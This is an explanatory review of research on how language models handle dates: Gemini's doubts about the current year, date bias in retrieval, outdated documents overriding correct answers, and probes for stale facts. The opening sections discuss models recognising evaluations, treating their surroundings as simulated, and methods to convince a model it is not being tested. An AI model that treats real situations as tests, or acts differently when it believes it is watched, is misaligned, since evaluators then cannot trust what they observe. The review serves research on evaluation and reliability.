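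The experiment used only one student model and 10,000 prompts, a small set for fine-tuning. The researchers didn't try replacing the responses in Gemini's own fine-tuning data, where other examples might show the habit, or investigate how Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired it.

### Does reinforcement learning play a part?

A companion post by the same Google DeepMind team bears on that last question. The team gave the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT, then compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as RL. The two kinds of model scored about the same on tests of misaligned decisions, refusals, unsafe answers and cheating at programming tasks, and they recognised tests about equally often.

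The team doesn't mention date confusion when describing these tests, but its later study lists it among the traits of a Gemini model that has had only SFT. The confusion can therefore arise without RL on that same model. The similar rates of recognising tests also suggest that RL on these particular models isn't the main source of their suspicion.

RL could still have created the habit in an earlier model, which then passed it on by writing training examples for later models. The Google DeepMind team points out that traits a teacher model acquires, for instance through RL, transfer easily this way. The artificial-task and copying explanations would then describe two stages of the same process.

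Models may also suspect they are being tested for different reasons depending on the developer. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* traces this suspicion mostly to alignment fine-tuning in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but to RL on difficult tasks in an earlier experimental model.

### Other developers' models and later releases

Google DeepMind's results suggest that Gemini and other models differ in their degree of date confusion, although Google DeepMind describes it as something that Gemini has and other models do not. If every teacher model scored higher than its student, then the teachers Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 must have expressed at least some doubt that the year was 2026.

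A LessWrong forum user who had read the Google DeepMind study quickly compared three downloadable models. Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B doubted the date, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did. This is weak evidence because the user gave no figures and didn't have the team's 800 prompts, but it suggests that the problem extends beyond Google. The two Claude examples, in which the models gave the year 2026 as a reason to think their surroundings were simulated, also suggest this.

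Gemini 3.1 Pro still had the habit of doubting dates strongly enough to pass it on. Google DeepMind warns that its findings about fine-tuning may not hold for future Gemini versions. Anthropic's newer models show some improvement on the broader problem of explaining away inconvenient evidence, including evidence that a target was real. Anthropic scored the extent of this from 1 (best) to 10. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6, compared with about 4 for Mythos 5 and 4.5 to 5.9 for most older models. The scenarios covered many kinds of excuse, so the scores don't measure how often the newer models still doubt a date.

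### When is doubt reasonable?

A model that accepted every date would be easy to fool, because prompts sometimes contain false ones. Researchers who study models' sense of time have told them it is 1900 or 2250, and people who test models often set a scenario in the future.

Andon Labs' *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* describes a case in which a model was right to doubt the date it was given. The company tests models in simulated businesses, and one simulation was set on 10 August 2026. OpenAI's software had separately given GPT-5-mini the date 17 September 2025. In its reasoning, the model noticed the conflict and planned to mention it and ask the user whether to simulate the later date. This was a nuisance for Andon Labs because the model then began to question other parts of the simulation.

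GPT-5-mini had much better grounds for doubt than Gemini did, because two dates in its prompt contradicted each other and at least one had to be wrong. In Kaufman's example, Gemini's search results agreed with the date in its prompt, and only the model's own assumption about the year contradicted them.

That assumption is a poor guide because people can use a released model only after its cutoff, often a year or more later. A date before the cutoff should therefore seem more suspicious than one after it.

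A hypothetical example shows how much the starting assumption matters. Suppose that of every 1,000 prompts dated a year after the cutoff, 950 give the true date and 50 are tests with a false one. The model then runs a search, which finds several articles with matching dates for 90 per cent of the true dates but only 10 per cent of the false ones, because few testers forge search results. Matching articles therefore turn up for 855 true dates and 5 false ones, so a model that finds them should be 99.4 per cent sure of the date.

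A model that judged by its training text might instead start by giving the date a 0.1 per cent chance of being correct, because nearly every passage it has read about that year was a forecast or fiction. The same search results would raise this only to about 0.9 per cent. The model would still be almost certain that the date was false, even though it had updated correctly.

Some testers now go further and try to make models believe false statements. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small Qwen model to treat any statement inside a special marker in its prompt as its own knowledge. Testers could use this method to convince a model that it isn't being tested. It worked less well for invented events dated after the model's training cutoff. The model had no memory of such events, so it tended to say that the information came from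 the prompt.

Before this training, when the Qwen model went along with a statement in the prompt, it almost always cited the prompt as the source. A model can therefore use information it cannot check, and cite its source, without treating the whole situation as fictional.

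## What happens when a retrieved document is outdated or carries a false date?

When a search returns several passages, their dates can affect which ones a model relies on, even if the dates are false. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* by adding invented publication dates to otherwise unchanged passages.

### False dates on unchanged passages

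In many search systems, a fast program finds perhaps a hundred passages that share words with the query, then a language model sorts them by relevance. Fang and colleagues had seven models do this sorting for 129 queries from two public test collections. They then put a line such as "Published on: 2025/01/01" in front of every passage and had each model sort its own list again. They dated the last passage 2025, the one above it 2024, and so on up to the first, which they dated 1926. A model that sorted only by date, newest first, would have reversed its list.

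All seven models moved passages with later dates into the top ten. The average year there rose by between 0.82 (Qwen2.5-72B on one collection) and 4.78 (Llama 3 8B on the other), and the largest move by a single passage was 95 places. Neighbouring passages in the list were dated one year apart, so a complete reversal would have raised the average by 90 years. Even the largest rise was only about a twentieth of that.

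The design may also exaggerate the preference. The top ten passages start with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that enters from below makes the group newer, even if the model moved it for no particular reason. A model may well change the order slightly when it sorts the passages a second time without any dates, but Fang and colleagues report no such run for comparison.

Their other experiment is easier to interpret. They asked four downloadable models to choose the more relevant passage from pairs that human assessors had rated equally relevant. They then added the date 1980 to the chosen passage and 2025 to the other, kept the order the same, and asked again. Llama 3 8B changed its choice in 25.2 per cent of pairs and Qwen2.5-72B in 8.9 per cent. Some of these changes may still have been caused by the added text rather than the dates, since no run gave the later date to the passage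 the model had already chosen.

Larger models were generally steadier than smaller ones from the same developer. But Llama 3 70B changed its choice in 21.0 per cent of pairs, compared with 12.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, which is a tenth of its size. For highly relevant passages, Llama 3 70B did worse than the 8B version. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

Favouring newer text is often reasonable. If two articles name different chief executives and both were right when written, the newer one is usually the better guide to the present. The date shouldn't matter for a question about why the sky is blue. The models in this experiment had to judge only relevance, and many of the dates were impossible because the passages came from modern web pages. A careful reader would have distrusted a date of 1926 on a passage about mobile phones. Favouring later dates also rewards publishers who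 change the date on a page and little else, as Lancheres found many of them doing.

A document's date is one of several cues that affect which claims a model accepts. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models given conflicting evidence followed recency more consistently than explicit information about which source was reliable. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that 13 models largely favored the same kinds of source, but that repeating a claim from a low-credibility source could reverse this preference. Repetition could help outdated claims in particular, because many old copies of articles remain online.

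### When an outdated document overrules a correct memory

A retrieved passage can also contradict what a model learned in training. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict. It calls a contradiction within the training data, such as two different teams listed for LeBron James, an intra-memory conflict. An old article that names X as chief executive would cause a context-memory conflict in a model that has learned that Y now holds the job.

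Whether a model relies on a retrieved document or its own knowledge depends partly on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models often favour their own knowledge over the supplied text. Conflicts between the two did a lot of harm in tasks that depended on knowledge, even when the prompt told the model which to use, but little in tasks that needed hardly any.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied cases where the model's memory is right and the document is out of date. They collected 317 reversals from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One such reversal came in 2024, when the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a precedent that had required judges to defer to government agencies for four decades. Each item has a question, the currently correct answer, the previously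 correct answer, and a document supporting each answer.

Ahmed and colleagues count an answer as poisoned if the model is right without a document but no longer right after reading an outdated one. The poisoning rate is the share of initially correct answers that become poisoned. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B answered 56 medical questions correctly without a document and got 37 of them wrong after reading the outdated document, a rate of 66 per cent.

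The documents were very short. In the neutral version, the model saw only a line with the document's year and recommendation, followed by the question. Other versions called the document "most current", told the model to follow it if it conflicted with prior knowledge, or did both. The medical results were as follows.

| What the prompt added | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral) | 37% | 30% |
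| The label "most current" | 61% | 34% |
| An instruction to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| Both | 76% | 66% |

The instruction roughly doubled the rate. In each model, it turned 19 right answers into wrong ones and corrected none. But the higher figures partly measure how well the models follow instructions, because the researchers told them to do what was then counted as a failure. The 30 and 37 per cent are a better guide to how far these models rely on an old document without being told to. The published wording of the neutral prompt gives the document's year but not the current date, so a model would have had to assume the current date to work out the document's age.

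With the instruction in place, the rate varied widely between subjects.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not generally less likely to be misled by outdated documents. The largest Llama model has both the highest and the lowest rate in the table. When given the current document instead, with the same instruction, six models each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly. These models readily used the documents they were given, whether or not the content still applied.

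GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, answered 92 to 100 per cent of the questions correctly without a document, depending on the subject. A single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The paper doesn't specify the prompt for this test, but the results reported alongside it come from the prompt with the instruction. If GPT-5.5 got the same instruction, the 74 overturned medical answers mainly show that it followed it.

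A model may still follow a document that it labels uncertain when asked about it separately. In separate prompts that gave both the document's date and the current date, Ahmed and colleagues asked two models to label each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 76 of the 87 outdated ones uncertain. Among the questions whose document it labelled uncertain, it answered 49 correctly without the document, but it got 36 of those wrong when told to follow the document. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones, so the label was not a reliable sign that a recommendation was outdated.

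### The same document on two dates

The outdated and current documents in those tests recommended different things, so a model could have been reacting to the content. To isolate the effect of time, Ahmed and colleagues picked 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old advice stopped applying. Each model saw each old document in two prompts that differed only in the evaluation date, the date for which it had to answer. One date fell before the change and the other after it. A model that handled time correctly would choose the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one.

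The prompts came in three versions. The first gave only the dates, the second added a sentence on when the evidence stopped applying, and the third added that information in a small table instead. Each model's score was the share of times it gave the old answer while the advice was valid, minus the share after the advice changed. A perfect model scores 1. A model that gives the old answer 48 times out of 50 before the change and 42 times out of 50 afterwards scores 0.96 − 0.84, or 0.12.

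| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched correctly on only 6 and 7 of the 50 reversals with dates alone, but on 47 to 50 with an end date. The small models improved much less.

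The dates-only prompt doesn't say when the older advice stopped being valid, so a model could fail even if it handles dates perfectly. Suppose a guideline from 2010 recommends a drug, the advice changes in 2019, and the two evaluation dates are 2018 and 2020. Neither date shows that the advice changed in 2019, so the model has to remember the change and roughly when it occurred. Once the prompt contains the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. In the experiment, large models could apply an end date but rarely supplied one themselves. Repeating it with only those reversals that a model can date from memory would show whether the model lacks the knowledge or fails to use it.

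Ahmed and colleagues also tested the internal workings of the two large models, using up to 20 reversals per model on which the model preferred the right answer at both dates. They took the numbers the model computed at the evaluation date's position in each prompt and swapped them between the two prompts, much as van Adrichem and colleagues did with years. The swap moved almost the whole preference from one answer to the other, and in Llama 3.1 70B it changed the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 2,500. The same swap at the document's own date had almost no effect, as expected, because that date was the same in both prompts. Some of the components responsible also helped the model decide whether an ordinary number was above a threshold, so the models seem to use a general ability to compare quantities when they judge validity.

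### Outdated passages beside current ones

A search often returns a current passage along with the outdated one, which should make the task easier because the newer passage shows that something has changed. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan et al., 2025) tested this with questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. One question was who holds the British court office of Master of the Horse, which passed from Lord de Mauley to Lord Ashton of Hyde. The prompts included the current date, the date each passage was last modified, and an instruction to use the most up-to-date information.

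A correct answer scored 1, "Unsure" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1, with the average expressed as a percentage. Llama 3.1 70B scored 89.12 with one current and one irrelevant passage. Replacing the irrelevant passage with an outdated one lowered its score to 72.95 and raised the share of wrong answers to about 10 per cent. GPT-4o, tested on a smaller sample, dropped from 89.5 to 65.5. Adding more irrelevant passages barely affected either model, so the outdated claim caused the drops, not the extra text.

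The order of the two passages mattered too.

| Model | Newest passage first | Oldest passage first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.8 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 71.4 |

The Llama models did better when the current passage came first, and the other two did better when it came last. A model that relied on the dates would score the same in both columns. Unlike the dates-only prompts of Ahmed and colleagues, these prompts contained everything needed to find the right answer, so missing knowledge can't explain the errors. Still, Llama 3.1 70B answered between 75 and 90 per cent of the questions correctly, depending on the order.

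The results were far worse when the only useful passage was outdated. The three downloadable models answered 71 to 83 per cent of the questions incorrectly. They gave fewer wrong answers with no passages at all, 2 to 29 per cent, because they mostly answered "Unsure".

But a sensible reader would also have trusted these passages. The prompts gave the date as 1 November 2024, so the outdated copies were at most five months old, and most facts on Wikipedia don't change in five months. Ouyang and colleagues selected facts that had changed, and Ahmed and colleagues collected reversals, so neither study shows how often outdated documents mislead models in everyday use.

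Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a test from invented facts about companies, such as how much a supermarket had reduced its food waste, so that models couldn't answer from memory. The stale documents in the test are between six months and three years older than the correct one and present their figures as current, so only the date at the top shows their age. The researchers also propose a method that favours documents that seem to contain an answer and from which the model can continue confidently. The method's largest improvement was on this test, but the test also includes false and irrelevant documents, so the overall gain doesn't show that the method helps with stale ones.

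### Why the same models seem to overuse and underuse dates

Fang and colleagues found that a date can change which passage a model prefers, while Ahmed and colleagues found that dates barely change its answer. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) helps to reconcile these results with an experiment on capture dates. Models received two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with the true date of its last revision, and answered a question about a day by which both versions existed. One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The August 2024 version named the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the July 2025 version named the Boston Bruins.

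Each version also had an invented capture date, which is irrelevant to the question because saving an old page doesn't update it. In one prompt, the newer version carried the capture date 16 July and the older one 17 July, and in the other the researchers swapped the dates. The swap reduced the share of correct answers by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five downloadable models. Qwen2.5-72B's share fell from 77.1 to 28.3 per cent. In almost all of the cases where a correct answer was lost, the model gave the older version's answer instead.

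Telling the models not to choose by capture date hardly helped, and they still lost at least 37.9 points. The effect was larger, at more than 92 points, for short records about invented companies and people, so it doesn't depend on remembered answers.

The models tended to choose the version whose capture date matched the date in the question. A preference for the newest date can't explain this result, because they chose the older version when its capture date was the earlier of the two. Dates close to the one in the question often had a similar effect, while swapping two distant dates made much less difference. The models seem to have treated a matching date as a sign that the passage was the right one, without considering what the date meant.

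That explains how dates can matter both too much and too little. A model can choose between two passages by comparing their date labels, even if it misinterprets them, which is how it comes to prefer the reposted magazine article to the company notice. Deciding whether a claim still applies requires information about when the claim stopped being true, and neither a publication date nor a capture date provides that. If the model finds only the article, it has no other label to compare, and it will probably repeat that X is chief executive whatever the date on the page.

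Newer and more careful models are less easily misled by irrelevant dates. Letting Qwen3.5-35B reason before answering reduced its loss in a comparable test from 30.1 to 11.1 points. The dates had only small effects on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 with the Wikipedia pages, and these models rarely switched to the older answer with the invented records. Nobody has reported how the two perform when their only source is a single old document and only the evaluation date changes.

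### Sorting documents by date

One remedy is to remove outdated documents before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a simple re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before passing the best one to the model. It takes the four documents closest in meaning to the question and gives each a score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

Similarity measures how closely the document matches the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. The last term is 1 if the document contains explicit language about one rule replacing another, and 0 otherwise.

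In an invented example, the index covers 2004 to 2024. An outdated guideline from 2014 has a similarity of 0.80 and a recency of 0.5, which average to a score of 0.65. The current guideline, from 2024, has a similarity of 0.70 and a recency of 1, so it scores 0.85 and ranks first. If the two dates were swapped, the outdated guideline would rank first, with 0.90 to the current one's 0.60.

| Subject and model | Poisoning without re-ranker | With re-ranker, correct dates |
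|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

With correct dates, the re-ranker reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 points, though more than half of the answers were still poisoned. One reason may be that in an index covering a hundred years, a ten-year difference adds only 0.05 to the score, which a slightly closer match in wording can cancel out. Without dates, three of the four rates fell by 1 to 4 points and the other rose slightly, but none of these changes was statistically significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document in any of the four subjects. Because many web pages have refreshed or missing dates, the gain on the open web would probably be smaller than in the table.

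Favouring recent documents can also remove the right ones from search results. Ouyang and colleagues built a search engine over current and past versions of Wikipedia articles. Without a preference for recent pages, the top five results included an outdated document for 88 per cent of questions and the right current document for 87 per cent. When they added a penalty for age, these figures fell to 50 and 70 per cent respectively.

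### Stating when a rule applies

End dates worked in the matched test, which suggests that documents should state the period in which they are valid. Laws and regulations often do this, since an amendment normally names the rule it replaces and the day it takes effect. The earlier version is still the right answer for questions about its own period. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs rules issued between 1969 and 2025.

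Even with the right documents in the prompt, the best model, GPT-5.2, identified the value in force on a given date only 75 per cent of the time. Large models scored nearly perfectly in the matched test, where a single line gave the end date. In this test, the models had to find the end date in long documents that mix Bangla and English and often use two calendars.

The models did much worse when the prompt also contained a statement based on the wrong version of a rule. With the correct documents supplied, the best score was 27.6 per cent. A wrong date could reduce an otherwise correct answer to zero, but the same marking applied to the questions without a misleading statement. A user could easily create this situation by pasting an old rule into a question.

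Organisations can also keep a separate record of which document replaced which, but such records are rarely complete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when one has gaps. They gave models an answer that cited an internet technical standard, along with the titles, dates and summaries of that standard and a newer one. The models had to judge whether the cited standard was still in force. For 24 superseded standards, the researchers deleted the replacement from the record, which then listed the old standard as "in force".

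| Model | Replaced standards detected without the record | With the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

All four models did better when they read the two summaries without the record. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't solve the problem. Warning the models that the record was incomplete, or presenting its entry as an unverified note, restored most of the lost detections in every model except Gemma. But these changes also brought back false alarms, in which the models rejected standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced.

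## Why do models state outdated facts from memory as if they were current?

Ahmed and colleagues showed that an outdated document can override a model's correct memory, but a model's memory also goes out of date on its own. The reader usually can't tell from the wording that a fact is outdated. For example, a model that has learned a former chief executive's name gives it in the present tense, without a warning.

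### How training text favours older answers

Suppose a model's training data contain articles from 2018 that say "the chief executive is W", articles from 2021 that name X, and articles from late 2023 that name Y. Each statement was true when written, and the model learns all three names in pre-training. The articles about Y look like the older ones, and few mention that Y will one day leave, so the model has little text from which to learn that the latest name may later become outdated.

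Older answers have also had more time to accumulate in training data. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) searched the training data of the OLMo models for reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. Earlier reviews appeared more often than later ones, probably because news reports and follow-up studies had had longer to repeat them. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted the training documents that contained the answer to each of its test questions, and found that a small model was more than twice as accurate on questions with the most common answers as on those with the rarest. However, it compared different questions, not old and new answers to the same question.

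### Three kinds of wrong answer

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) sorts wrong answers by what the model could have known at its training cutoff. The examples come from Llama 2 7B, whose cutoff is September 2022.

| Kind of error | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale recall: right at the cutoff, wrong now | Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro |
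| Already out of date at the cutoff | Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| Invention | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva, a Croatian football club, in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić |

Wolf was still governor in September 2022, so the model had learned the right answer for its time. Tuchel had left Paris before the cutoff, so the training data could already have contained a more current answer. Bilić is a real football coach, but Wikidata, the public database the researchers used to check answers, doesn't list him among Lokomotiva's coaches.

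The paper calls the Tuchel case "stale recall" and the Wolf case "obsolete-current", so its figures for "stale recall" concern people who had left before the cutoff.

When the right answer had changed since the cutoff, Llama 2 gave 165 answers of the Wolf kind, 190 of the Tuchel kind and 864 invented answers. All six models in the study gave more invented answers than the other two kinds combined. These are small models with cutoffs in 2024 or earlier, and larger, newer ones probably invent fewer names.

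### When a model knows the newer answer and gives the older one

A model may give an answer that was already out of date at its training cutoff because it never learned the newer one, or because it learned both but still gives the older one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They collected 8,746 changes of political leader, chief executive, chairperson or head coach between 2010 and 2024, then compared the probabilities that four small base models gave to the older and newer names.

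When asked a plain question such as "Who is the head coach of this club?", each model preferred the older name in 53 to 54 per cent of cases. If a model then switched clearly to the newer name when the question began with "As of" and a suitable date, the researchers counted the case as a conflict. Conflicts made up 4.1 to 10.3 per cent of the handovers for which a model gave the newer name a reasonable probability.

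Putting only "In" and the date before the plain question produced the newer name in 61 to 81 per cent of the conflicts. This rate is high partly because the researchers had selected cases where a similar cue worked. More surprisingly, an instruction to give the current, most up-to-date fact worked in only 15 to 42 per cent.

Llama 3.1 8B had 596 conflicts of this kind, about an eighth of the cases in which it preferred the older name. In the rest, the date didn't clearly lead the model to a newer name, so it may not have learned the newer name well enough.

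*ViAdminShift* provides stronger evidence from current models. When the question mentioned Vietnam's 2025 reform, 20 of the 67 models tested could recall the new province for at least half of a set of old addresses. Without that reminder, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone no more than 11 per cent of the time. Adding "as of" and a recent date to the question, with no mention of the reform, raised that rate to 100 per cent for six of the 20.

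A question about an old address may prompt an old answer, so the researchers also asked about wards, the smallest local units, by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first 85 to 93 per cent of the time, which suggests that the old address had prompted their outdated answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82 per cent of the ward names that had also existed before the reform.

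### A probe for facts that have changed

In stale recall, the model has no newer answer to give. Elbadry and colleagues asked whether a model's internal activity still differs when a fact has changed since the model's cutoff. They wrote 3,511 questions on 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. Each question names a year between 2010 and 2026. They counted a fact as changed for a given model if the correct answer dates from after that model's cutoff.

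As a model began to write its answer, the researchers recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer computes. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the fact has changed. They tested the probe on facts it had not been trained on.

They measure success by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen changed fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. If two changed facts score 0.9 and 0.6 and three unchanged ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the changed fact scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

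The year in the question could make this task too easy. A model with a cutoff in September 2022 can't have missed a change in 2015, so a probe could do well by treating all early years as safe. The researchers therefore trained and tested the probes again on only the years after each model's cutoff. The last column below shows how well token entropy does on the same questions. Entropy is low when a model puts most of its probability on one next token, and high when it spreads the probability over many.

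| Model | Training cutoff | Probe, all years | Probe, years after the cutoff | Token entropy, years after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 0.975 | 0.951 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.973 | 0.929 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.959 | 0.932 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.854 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.825 | 0.55 |
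| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.57 |

Other methods based on confidence or correctness also performed close to chance, averaging between 0.49 and 0.57 across the six models. One samples ten answers and checks whether they agree, which fails because a model can give the same outdated name ten times. Another applies a probe trained to detect false statements to the model's activations.

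### Why confidence is a poor warning

Suppose two histories are identical until June 2023, but X leaves the company that September in only one of them. A model trained on text up to June 2023 would have the same parameters in both, so it would name X with the same confidence. That confidence can reflect how well the training text supported the name, but not what happened afterwards.

Confidence still helps distinguish outdated answers from correct ones. Average entropy, which is higher when a model is less confident, was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for answers naming people who had left before the cutoff and 2.93 for invented answers. About 31 per cent of the answers naming people who had already left were more confident than the median correct answer, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two groups were equally confident. But at the threshold the researchers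 chose, a warning based on high entropy would still have missed 55 per cent of these outdated answers.

The AUROCs near 0.5 come from a harder comparison, between all changed facts and all unchanged ones. The models were often wrong about unchanged facts too. Llama 2 answered 279 questions about them correctly and gave 1,611 answers that the researchers classed as inventions. So in this comparison, low confidence is weak evidence that a fact has changed.

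Elbadry and colleagues don't report separate entropy figures for answers like the Wolf example. Models may well be more confident in these than in other outdated answers, because the newest text in the training data supports them.

Asking a model how sure it is also has the weakness that its stated confidence tends to rise with the fame of the subject. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with the fame of the person or thing in the question, and with whether the model had known the fact beforehand. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.31 with fame and 0.21 with prior knowledge. For Claude, it was 0.38 with fame and 0.39 with prior knowledge. If a model is confident about who holds an office because the office is famous, it will stay confident after someone else takes over.

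### What can the probe be reading?

The probe can't detect X's departure either, because it reads activations that would be the same whether X left or stayed. It can only detect something that tends to go with later changes.

Even after the control, the year in the question is one possible explanation for the classifier's results. A person in office at the end of 2022 is more likely to have left by 2026 than by 2023. Suppose a test has 100 questions for each year from 2023 to 2026, and the answer has changed for 20, 40, 55 and 65 of them. Ranking the questions by year alone would give an AUROC of 0.69. The reported results fit this explanation. The AUROC is highest for Llama 2, which has the most years after its cutoff, and lowest for the three models with the fewest. Those three also have fewer changed facts for the classifier to learn from, which could also explain the pattern. Elbadry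 and colleagues report no score for a classifier that sees only the year, so it is unclear how much the activations add.

The probe may also be relying on the expected length of a tenure. Football coaches change jobs far more often than companies change owners, so the probe may only be detecting the kind of position. It could also use information the model has about a particular person. Pennsylvania's constitution barred Wolf from a third consecutive term, and text from before September 2022 could have mentioned the coming election. Using such information would be real foresight, and useful. But the paper doesn't report results separately for each kind of position, so a short table of average tenures might account for much of the probe's accuracy.

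Models could also state outdated facts because their training data contain little text about changes near the cutoff. If an official is replaced around then, only a few training documents may name the successor, and the model may hold traces of both answers. Elbadry and colleagues suggest that models have partial evidence of the newer answer. Such evidence can't explain how a probe would detect a 2025 change in a model whose training data end in 2022.

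Models may also retain some information about when they learned a fact. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts about people with made-up names, one set after another. A linear probe distinguished names in the first set from those in the last with about 90 per cent accuracy. The signal also grew with the amount of training on a set, so it could reflect how much text supports a fact. However, pre-training usually mixes text from many years, so the order in which a model learns facts is a poor guide to their dates.

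As further evidence that the probe detects what each model has learned, Elbadry and colleagues gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that changed between the two models' cutoffs. If a coach left in March 2023, for instance, the change came after Llama 2's cutoff but before Mistral's. Each model had its own probe, and across twelve pairs, the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score 97.5 to 99.8 per cent of the time. The researchers argue that the wording cannot explain this difference, because the questions were the same.

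But each probe had learned from labels based on its own model's cutoff, so it could have learned how many years after that cutoff a change becomes likely. A rule that ignored the person and scored each question only by the years since the model's cutoff would always give the model with the earlier cutoff the higher score.

In a further check on all six models, the probe gave low scores to answers naming a former office-holder when the right answer hadn't changed since the cutoff, and high scores when it had. This rules out the explanation that the probe reacts whenever a model names a former office-holder.

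Elbadry and colleagues also tried to change the models' answers. They calculated the average difference in activations between outdated and correct answers about heads of government, then added large amounts of this difference, called a direction, to the activations. This made the outdated name less probable in all five models tested. Similar shifts between names occurred in most models when the original answer was correct or invented, so the researchers conclude that the direction reflects competition between possible answers rather than staleness specifically. Removing the direction changed none of Llama 2's 300 test answers and fewer than one in ten overall in three other models, which suggests that the models make little use of it when answering.

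Their broadest claim is that methods based on confidence must fail, because the signal for changed facts is separate from the signals for correctness and uncertainty. When they removed those two signals from the activations and retrained the probe, its AUROC changed by at most 0.001. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each layer of Llama 2 7B computes 4,096 numbers per token, and removing two combinations of them leaves many others from which the probe could recover the same information.

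Two other results give reason for caution. Hossain and colleagues also trained a probe to find cases where a model knew the newer name but preferred the older one. Its AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66. The probe couldn't use a year because their plain questions named none, but its targets were also rarer and of a different kind. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) studied methods that estimate how likely a model is to be right. They argue that many of these methods can fit one version of a model well without relying on what the model knows, and then fail on a later version. Training on several versions helped.

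A more decisive test would use one model and pairs of people who, at the cutoff, had held the same kind of post for the same length of time. In each pair, one person would have left by the year in the question and the other would have stayed. If the probe distinguished them no better than chance, its success elsewhere would come from the year, the job and the length of service. If it still did well, the model would probably have learned hints of the coming departure.

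### Using the signal to trigger a search

The probe could be useful even if it detects only general clues, because a system could search the web whenever the score is high. Elbadry and colleagues say this is about as accurate as searching whenever a model seems uncertain and requires fewer searches, but they give no figures for accuracy or the number of searches.

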